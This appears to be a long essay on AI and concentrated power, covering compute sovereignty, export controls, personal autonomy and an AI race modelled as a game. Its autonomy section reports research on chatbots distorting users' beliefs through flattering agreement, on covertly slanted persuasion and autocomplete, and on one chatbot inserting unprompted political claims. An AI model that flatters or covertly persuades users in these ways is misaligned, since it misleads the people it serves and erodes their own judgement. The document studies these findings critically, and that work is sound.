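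Resilience can stop more attacks and limit the harm from those that succeed. A hospital with offline records and practised staff might recover from a cyberattack in days instead of weeks. Resilience makes the table above less frightening for most crimes, since a society can survive many successful frauds, but it helps much less with an attack that kills hundreds of millions of people.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to spread through society gradually, which would leave time to adapt. There will probably be time if Erdil is right, but there might be much less if Kokotajlo is right about an intelligence explosion before 2029. Both sides' arguments therefore depend on a forecast about speed as well as a judgement about attack and defence.

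Some planners want to protect against both dangers. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from the think tank RAND that would give the US government a clearer view of who has computing power and help citizens and firms respond to shocks. The strategy aims to keep options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. Monitoring who has the chips concentrates power much less than owning them all, although a government could also misuse that information.

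### Giving everyone their own AI

The writer Michael Dickens would prefer an international treaty that pauses the development of advanced AI. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) considers wide access to artificial superintelligence as a fallback. Dickens means that people should have their own AI rather than vote on how to use a single system, which a majority could use to impose its wishes on everyone else.

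Dickens sketches a gradual plan for sharing superintelligence, because someone who built one outright might keep it instead of handing out copies. Everyone first gets a capable assistant that falls short of superintelligence. Developers then improve AI in steps so small that a new generation could never defeat all the older systems combined, and they share each generation before building the next. A developer who withheld a new generation would risk a conflict with the rest of the world and would lose it. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the problem of a builder who won't share.

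The plan also depends on who has the chips. As a crude approximation, a group's strength is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its AI. A developer with 10% of the world's computing power would need AI more than nine times as good as everyone else's to outmatch them. With 25%, it would need AI more than three times as good, and with over half, it could win with AI no better than theirs. Sharing models while a few companies keep most of the computing power would therefore leave very little room for error.

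If the plan worked, it would protect civil liberties much as they are protected now, by ensuring that nobody is far stronger than everyone else. Dickens doubts that it would help against terrorists if attacking is easier than defending. Many superintelligent systems with different goals could also fight or threaten each other, with terrible results for anyone caught in between. Wide access would protect only those who could use AI assistants, which would leave out farm animals and perhaps digital minds, if any come to exist.

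Wide access would still require central supervision. To keep the steps small, governments would need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips, and a way to shut down the data centres of a country or company that broke the rules. Whoever could shut down those data centres would have a good deal of power over everyone who relied on them.

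## Countries that depend on foreign computing

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. A French hospital that used Fable 5 to triage patients would have lost access to it for more than two weeks, and French voters had no say in the order.

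### Sovereignty and self-determination

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its territory. Self-determination is a people's ability to govern itself. The UN's two human rights covenants of 1966 both begin by declaring it a right of all peoples. A state can be sovereign even if its people lack self-determination. For example, North Korea's government doesn't take orders from abroad, but North Koreans have no say in what it does.

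Foreign control of computing threatens both sovereignty and self-determination. If a French ministry keeps its records with an American company, the US government can override French decisions about French offices, and France loses some sovereignty. Self-determination can shrink without any foreign order, for example if a parliament drops a tax on cloud companies because it fears that the health service's software would stop working. The state keeps its legal authority, but foreign pressure has kept voters from getting the tax they wanted. Losing a supplier is mostly a commercial problem for a single firm, but it becomes a problem for the government if most of the country's banks use that supplier.

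Countries can stockpile oil and many other imports, but not cloud services. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold enough oil to replace at least 90 days of net imports.

### Counting the world's AI data centres

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where customers can rent AI chips. They counted cloud regions, clusters of connected data centres in one area. In October 2023 they checked the websites of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips each region offered.

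Only 101 of the 187 cloud regions in the study offered AI chips, and these were in 30 of the 39 countries covered. China had 27 of them, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. The American regions had much better chips. Eight of them offered the H100, then Nvidia's best, and the only other region to offer it was in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions relied on the V100, released in 2017.

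Lehdonvirta and colleagues then grouped countries by what their chips could do. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had the H100 or the A100 (from 2020), which are suitable for training models. They called these countries the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only older chips, which are better suited to running finished models. The remaining countries were the "Compute Desert". A government in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trains a model on its territory. A government in the Compute South could probably only control which models run there, and a government in the Compute Desert couldn't use local public clouds to do either.

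The count treats a region with a handful of chips the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out Google's own chips and private sites. The ten experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so better data would probably show a wider gap.

The same team later added three European providers to its count and found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. South Africa was the only African country on the list and Brazil the only South American one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had been on the 2023 list, so the researchers probably changed which chips they counted, and the difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth.

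### Three tests, applied to France and South Africa

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, propose three tests of a country's control: how much AI computing power is on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. France and South Africa come out like this:

| Test | France | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Four cloud regions in 2023, one with AI chips, including the A100 | Three cloud regions in 2023, one with AI chips, only the V100 |
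| Cloud owner | Mostly US companies, but OVHcloud is French | Mostly foreign companies, including Amazon and Google |
| Chip designer | Nvidia (US) | Nvidia (US) |

France passes the first test, partly passes the second and fails the third. South Africa passes the first only weakly. *Beyond Energy* (2026) lists an Amazon cloud region in Cape Town and a Google one in Johannesburg, so foreign companies own most of the computing power that South Africans can rent locally. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced in 2025 that it would install thousands of chips in the country, but these chips also come from Nvidia.

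Where data is stored matters less if a foreign company holds it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. France's Health Data Hub, which pools medical records for research, chose Microsoft's cloud in 2019. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

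*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share by value was 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers couldn't identify the operators of more than half the projects.

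Failing the second test is the most urgent danger because a cloud owner can cut off a hospital the same afternoon. If a chip designer stops selling, the chips already installed keep running, perhaps for years. The tests also don't cover the model itself. Fable 5 would have stopped working even in a French-owned data centre in France, because the order bound Anthropic, whereas a downloaded open-weight model would have kept running.

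### The American and Chinese shares

According to the Epoch AI estimates described earlier, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, and Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total. These figures can't be compared directly because the first measures location and the second measures ownership. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. Adding its median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

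Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to help estimate its computing power. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw. They inferred which chips were inside from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time. They estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

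Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower that figure to about 5.5%. Comparing single sites doesn't show how many sites each country has, but the gap in chip production is also large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

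### American rules that apply abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, sometimes tightening the controls and sometimes loosening them. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries.

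The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimate for Horinger. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

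The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters. A Brazilian company that wants to build an AI data centre in São Paulo may need a US licence for the chips, while Amazon could build one there without it. The licences are meant to stop chips from reaching China, but the exemption makes it easier for these countries to host computing power if American companies own it.

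### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred Americans and American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

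Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, Khan. Microsoft didn't deny that Khan had lost the account, and its statement left unclear who had disconnected him.

Whoever shut off the account did so because of an American decision that the court had no power to reverse. The ICC sits in The Hague and had 125 member countries at the time, but the United States has never joined. Keeping the court's email on Dutch servers wouldn't have helped, because the sanctions bound Microsoft everywhere. This is a failure of the second test, and those 125 countries lost some control over an institution they had created together.

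The case is weaker evidence that Washington could or would cut off a whole country. The sanctions targeted one person, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) kept its other services. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. But Microsoft could lose, and the service could be suspended during the lawsuit. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

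### Free peoples and digital colonialism

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit extends his theory of domination from individuals to countries. He thinks a people is free if its citizens control their own state and no outside body, including foreign governments and multinational companies, can interfere with that state's choices at will. On this view, the French had reason to object to their dependence on Fable 5 even before the June order, because the American government already had the power to issue it. Sovereignty alone doesn't make a people free, since a dictator could end Washington's power over the state by expelling foreign cloud companies without giving citizens any control of it.

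Critics who write about "digital colonialism" think the word "domination" leaves out the history and the economics. The sociologist Michael Kwet made this argument in 2019, with South Africa as his main example. Colonial powers built railways to carry minerals to the ports, and the profits went abroad. Kwet argues that American companies now own the software, hardware and networks that South Africans depend on. The companies collect fees and data, local rivals struggle to grow, and American intelligence agencies get access to other countries' communications.

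One objection to calling this dependence colonial is that colonisers conquered territory and forced people to work, while South Africa's elected government can refuse to sign a contract with Amazon. Defenders of the label can cite Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who argued in 1965 that a state can be independent in law while outsiders direct its economy and therefore its policies. That reply works only where refusing would do the country serious harm. Richardson and colleagues found that Chinese companies operated data centres in Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, although the label may suggest that the problem is purely American or Western. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night, which China denied.

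Kwet's economic argument does not depend on the comparison to conquest. Even when a country has a secure contract with a foreign cloud company, most of the profits can still go abroad. Lower prices might fix that problem of fair distribution, but they would not address the problem of control raised by the Fable 5 order.

### Is self-sufficiency worth it?

Dependence often runs both ways, but this protects a country only if it can do comparable harm to the other side about as quickly. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, but after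 American pressure the Dutch government stopped the company from shipping its most advanced machines to China. South Africa mines most of the world's platinum, but a platinum embargo would take months to hurt anyone, while a cloud provider can stop a service at once.

Some governments may reasonably decide to trust an ally. Even Britain's intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's cloud, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*.

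Full self-sufficiency is also out of reach for nearly every country. The hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, almost twice South Africa's annual output and nearly a quarter of France's. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, finds several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make it easier to switch between them.

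A country that wants to switch providers still needs another source of computing power. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries share a small reserve, large enough to make dependence reversible. This seems more realistic than copying the whole supply chain, because a health service doesn't need to train the world's best model to get through a month without its usual one. It could switch to an open-weight model, for which it would mainly need enough chips and staff who had practised the switch.

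Companies already sell products that promise sovereignty. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* reports that Nvidia's chief executive has said every country needs "sovereign AI", for which Nvidia would supply the chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control, but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. That change can still help. A French-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips would depend on the United States for replacements and updates, but the US government would find it harder to shut down overnight than a data centre run by Microsoft.

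But national projects can create new dependence at home. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, warns that governments tend to concentrate their purchases on a national champion, which can then capture the project. French hospitals that had to use one French cloud might pay more for a worse service and find it no easier to leave. French courts and voters could at least constrain that company, whereas they have no authority over the US Commerce Department.

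Where citizens can't constrain their own government, sovereign computing may make things worse for them. Iran spent years building a domestic network that could keep banks and state services running without the global internet. In November 2019, when protests broke out over petrol prices, the government cut most of the country off from the global internet for about a week while security forces killed hundreds of people. The shutdown made it harder for Iranians to tell anyone abroad what was happening, and the domestic network made it less disruptive for the government.

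## Personal autonomy when a few systems advise many people

Even if a country owned every computer it used, its citizens might still ask the same chatbot which job to take, how to vote and whether to leave a partner. Whether they lose anything by asking depends on what personal autonomy is. Personal autonomy is roughly the capacity to form one's own aims and to act on them with adequate options.

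### The parts of autonomy

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. In his account, autonomy requires the mental abilities to make and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and when to sleep. He also imagined a woman on an island where a fierce animal constantly hunts her, so all her choices are about survival. Neither leads an autonomous life, although no other person is interfering with them.

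Many philosophers add that a person's aims must be their own. This is hard to define, because everyone gets their aims partly from parents, friends and schools. Under John Christman's test, an aim is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after thinking about it critically. A woman could easily pass this test even if she became a doctor because her parents wanted her to.

Autonomy is therefore different from freedom, at least when freedom means that nobody interferes or could interfere at will. The man in the pit is free in that sense because he has no master, but he isn't autonomous. Autonomy also differs from getting what one wants. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. The fox has no unsatisfied desires, but only because its desires shrank to fit its options. A music service could please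 all its listeners in the same way, by gradually narrowing what they like.

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) groups these conditions into authenticity, which means that people's beliefs and values are their own, and agency, which means that they can act on them. AI can affect one without the other. A biased loan program reduces applicants' agency by taking away options, while a feed that exploits users' weaknesses may undermine their authenticity by changing what they want.

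A single chatbot can give a person more options and also distort their beliefs. Suppose a tenant who can't afford a lawyer asks a chatbot to explain a lease. The tenant may learn about a right to repairs and so gain a real option. But if the chatbot also agrees with the tenant's unfounded suspicion that the landlord is plotting against them, it distorts the beliefs the tenant will act on.

### What concentration adds

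A bad financial adviser misleads a few clients at a time, but a change to a popular chatbot's instructions can mislead many people at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice. A subtler change would reach just as many people and be harder to detect.

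Suppose again that ten million voters are evenly split, this time in a referendum on nuclear power. They all ask a chatbot about it, but not necessarily the same one. Whichever side a chatbot's answers favor, 2% of its users switch their vote to that side.

| Who supplies the chatbots | People who change their vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model, leaning yes | 200,000 | Yes wins by 400,000 |
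| Ten equal models, five leaning each way | 200,000 | A tie |
| Ten equal models, each leaning at random | 200,000 | One side wins by about 98,000 on average |
| Ten equal models, all leaning yes | 200,000 | Yes wins by 400,000 |
| One model with 55% of users leaning yes, nine small ones leaning no | 200,000 | Yes wins by 40,000 |

If chatbots change people's votes by manipulating them, ten competing models violate the autonomy of just as many people as one model does. Competition protects the result of the vote, because the models' errors partly cancel out. If the ten models lean at random, the chance that they all lean the same way is only 1 in 512. But even nine rivals can't offset a model with more than half the users.

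Ten models may not lean independently, though, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that training models on people's ratings of their answers tends to favour the values of the social groups that design the models. Some researchers claim that different models answer open-ended requests so similarly that they form an "Artificial Hivemind".

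Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) rechecked the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found much of the evidence weak. The original researchers had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but answers to the same question will look more alike anyway. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and better prompts made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists, so nobody knows how close ten real models would come to the fourth row of the table.

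### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. By the paper's definition, which is narrower than a lasting loss of influence, an AI system disempowers someone to the extent that it leads them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values. For example, a busy person who wants to save a forest might let an AI system write to the planning authority for them. If the letter misstates their position, the action no longer expresses what they care about.

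Transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. The most common severe type was potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

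Some users had clearly acted on what Claude told them. The researchers found signs that this had caused harm through false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and through misguided actions in 0.018%. Some people sent a romantic interest a message Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users, and much less often by inventing facts. This danger differs from the one in the referendum, because a model that agrees with everyone pushes people further in the directions they were already going. It could harm many of them without moving the public to either side. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than usual, so a company that trains its model to win approval could make the problem worse while making its customers happier.

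The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have done better with advice from someone else or with none. The ratings are also fairly loose. Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and say so.

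### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Changing someone's mind doesn't in itself reduce their autonomy. People who reconsider after hearing a relevant fact are using the abilities that autonomy requires. Manipulation, as Prunkl describes it, targets weaknesses in how people make decisions, often covertly.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid 14,779 British adults to chat with an AI model for about seven minutes. Some of the models urged them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament, while a control group discussed something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. The models may therefore have done more to get people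 to act on their views than to change them, which seems a smaller threat to autonomy. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and people who aren't paid may not chat for seven minutes.

AI can also influence people who haven't asked for its opinion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about a contested issue, such as the death penalty, using software that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own views moved towards it. Warning them about the bias didn't prevent this. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions. However, the researchers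 assigned the topics, and few people write essays on the death penalty in ordinary life.

The best evidence about ordinary use is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their minds.

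Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes both the 2% in the referendum example and no effect.

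The hidden arguments had so little effect partly because few people saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of its users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Users also rated this version as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but more users would also notice.

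The experiment covered one policy that few Americans feel strongly about, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. On the other hand, they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could build a slant into a model through training and keep it there for years, and no experiment has tested the effect of that.

### Similar writing and lost skills

AI can make people's work more alike even if nobody is trying to influence them. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT made individual short stories more creative but the whole set less varied. *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports research that found signs of AI editing outside the laboratory, in up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024.

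These findings describe texts and are weak evidence of what the writers believe. A scientist who uses a chatbot to correct her English, for example, still has her own results. *The convergence paradox* points out that variety is a property of a group, so each person in it can feel original while the group becomes more uniform. Any loss of autonomy probably falls on readers, who have fewer different ideas to choose from, a loss of options in Raz's sense.

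The evidence on skills is more limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of Polish doctors who had used AI for several months to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

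A randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, is better evidence of cause and effect. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some of them with a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The experiment covered only a few lessons in one subject, so it can't show what years of use would do to an adult's judgement.

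People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The most important skills are the ones people need to notice when advice is wrong and to decide what they want.

### When delegation is still a person's own act

People have always relied on others who know more, as patients do with doctors and house buyers do with surveyors, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them less autonomous. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, Prunkl imagines a woman who asks a friend to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She hasn't given up her autonomy, because she chose this voluntarily and knew what she was agreeing to. Prunkl adds that if autonomy meant depending on nobody, almost no human being would have it.

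AI advice also reaches people who could never afford an expert, and they can ignore it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. But the system was biased, so they still accepted bad advice often. People also can't reject an influence they don't notice, as the writing experiment shows.

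Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, worries that people will increasingly choose among a machine's suggestions instead of forming their own thoughts, while whoever controls the AI decides how to frame the questions. He puts the chance that AI will do democracy more good than harm at "effectively zero". The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, especially since the one long experiment in ordinary use found little persuasion. His point about framing is harder to dismiss, because a user can reject every option on a list and still not think of one that was left out.

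Small changes to Sarah's story show when delegation stops being her own act. If a supermarket secretly pays John to buy its products, she no longer knows what she is agreeing to. If she has forgotten how to shop and nobody else will do it for her, she can't easily take the job back. And if she asks John what she ought to want from life and does whatever he says, she has handed over her aims as well as her shopping. But she could still make his answer her own by thinking it over and agreeing with it.

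By these standards, someone who asks a chatbot for the cheapest flight to Lisbon has delegated very little, since they chose the aim and can check the price. The case is less clear for someone who leaves her husband because a chatbot called him "toxic". She may have good reasons of her own, but she can't see what instructions the company gave the model or whether its training rewarded it for agreeing with her.

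Suppose, finally, that everyone in town asks John to do their shopping, and he does it honestly and well. Each person's decision is sensible and entirely their own. But John now determines what the local shops can afford to stock, and Sarah can't change that by buying her own groceries again.

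## Whether societies can still choose their technology

Sarah can't save the local shops by buying her own groceries, but the town's residents might save them together. They could agree to use the baker on certain days, or vote for a council that supports the market. Collective agency is the capacity of a group, such as a democratic public, to make a decision together and carry it out. The residents lack it if they can't agree, or if nobody can carry out what they decide.

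Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies only adapt to it. If this view is right, public debate cannot change how AI develops.

### Ellul, Mumford and the secret ballot

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest answer to this question in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any systematic method of getting results, from assembly lines to advertising. People can run a particular factory, but Ellul thought they could not control technique as a whole. In his account, armies and factories automated because automation became possible, and the reasons generals and managers gave hardly mattered.

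The American critic Lewis Mumford thought people had more choice. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) argues that two kinds of technology have coexisted since prehistoric times. Democratic technics are small, and the people who use them control them, as a potter controls a wheel. Authoritarian technics need a central organiser and a mass of interchangeable workers. Mumford thought that the pharaohs had built the pyramids with such a system, a machine made of human beings. Modern people put up with authoritarian technics, he argued, because they get comfort and entertainment in return, as long as they want only what the system can supply. A free chatbot that runs in somebody else's data centre fits this description well.

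The philosopher Mathias Risse treats such grand narratives as warnings because claims this sweeping are hard to establish. He is just as wary of hopeful narratives in which AI briefs every citizen on every issue, counts the votes and replaces judges with impartial software. Such narratives assume that each public question has a single most intelligent answer. They would also require a system so powerful that whoever hijacked it would control the state.

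Risse looks instead at the devices that democracies have used. In nineteenth-century America, political parties printed the ballots, so a man who had bought a vote could watch the voter hand in that party's ballot. Massachusetts adopted the secret, government-printed ballot statewide in 1888, copying an Australian invention, and most Americans were using it by 1896. The new ballot made bribery much harder, but it also made it harder for people who couldn't read to vote. This case is hard to explain with Ellul's theory because legislators changed a technology on purpose, against the wishes of politicians who profited from the old one.

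### Tomato harvesters and atomic bombs

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes technologies whose design settles a political question from technologies that require a certain political order. One example of the first kind is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed, which only large farms could use profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted against small farmers, but a different machine could have had different effects.

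Societies have less choice about how to control atomic bombs. Even the most democratic country has to keep them under a strict chain of command, because looser control would be too dangerous. Winner also asked whether a hierarchy inside a technical system has to spread to the society around it. For example, passengers who need a captain during a storm at sea don't need one to govern them ashore.

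Large-scale compute mostly resembles the harvester. Training a leading model takes many chips working in step, so somebody has to run the site, but that hierarchy need not extend beyond it. A company, a ministry or a group of countries could own the site. About two dozen countries jointly govern CERN, the laboratory near Geneva with the world's largest particle accelerator. Risse, writing before ChatGPT came out, reached a similar view of AI in general and compared AI to roads, which can connect poor districts to jobs or cut them off.

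A model's abilities might make compute more like the atomic bomb in needing strict control. If a model could help a stranger make a pandemic virus, its owner would need guards, secrecy and a short list of people with access, whether the owner was a company or a parliament. That need would come from the model's abilities, though, so a data centre that only translated documents wouldn't share it.

### The race as a game

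Veitch offers a legal form of determinism. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a kind of power that law can't classify as legal or illegal, and that authoritarian states will be no better at restraining it than democracies. This may be true of software that pays for its own computing and that nobody controls, but not of today's leading models, because governments can give orders to their owners, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

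A more convincing argument is that competition prevents anyone from slowing down, even if everyone would like to. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said that no company could slow down alone, and Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

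Suppose two companies share a market worth 10. If they keep pace with each other, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also brings some risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and the risk is the same whether one company races or both do, because it comes from the most advanced system. Multiplying each share by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the companies' average payoffs:

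| What they do | If racing carries a 10% risk | If racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races, one slows | 7.2 for the racer, 1.8 for the other | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 4.5 each | 2.5 each |

With a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A company earns more by racing whether its rival slows (7.2 against 5) or races (4.5 against 1.8). So both race and earn 4.5 each, although each would earn 5 if both slowed.

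With a 50% risk, a company whose rival slows gets 5 by slowing too and 4 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a company that slows alone gets 1 instead of 2.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these payoffs, a company should slow only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will. The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game once the risk passes 37.5%, the point at which racing alone is worth 5, the same as mutual restraint.

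These payoffs include only what the companies stand to lose. The people who would die in the disaster aren't players in the game, and they might want both companies to stop at a risk of 1%.

### What verification changes

In the assurance game, the companies lack only confidence in each other, so an inspector who can show each what the other is doing solves most of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if cheating has consequences. Suppose an agreement runs for a year, profits arrive evenly, and a company resumes racing as soon as it catches its rival cheating. A company that cheats undetected for a fraction d of the year earns 7.2d + 4.5(1 − d), which is more than the 5 it would earn by keeping the agreement only if d is above about 0.19, or roughly ten weeks. An inspector who finds cheating within a month would therefore make the agreement worth keeping, unless a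 month's head start gave the cheat a lasting lead.

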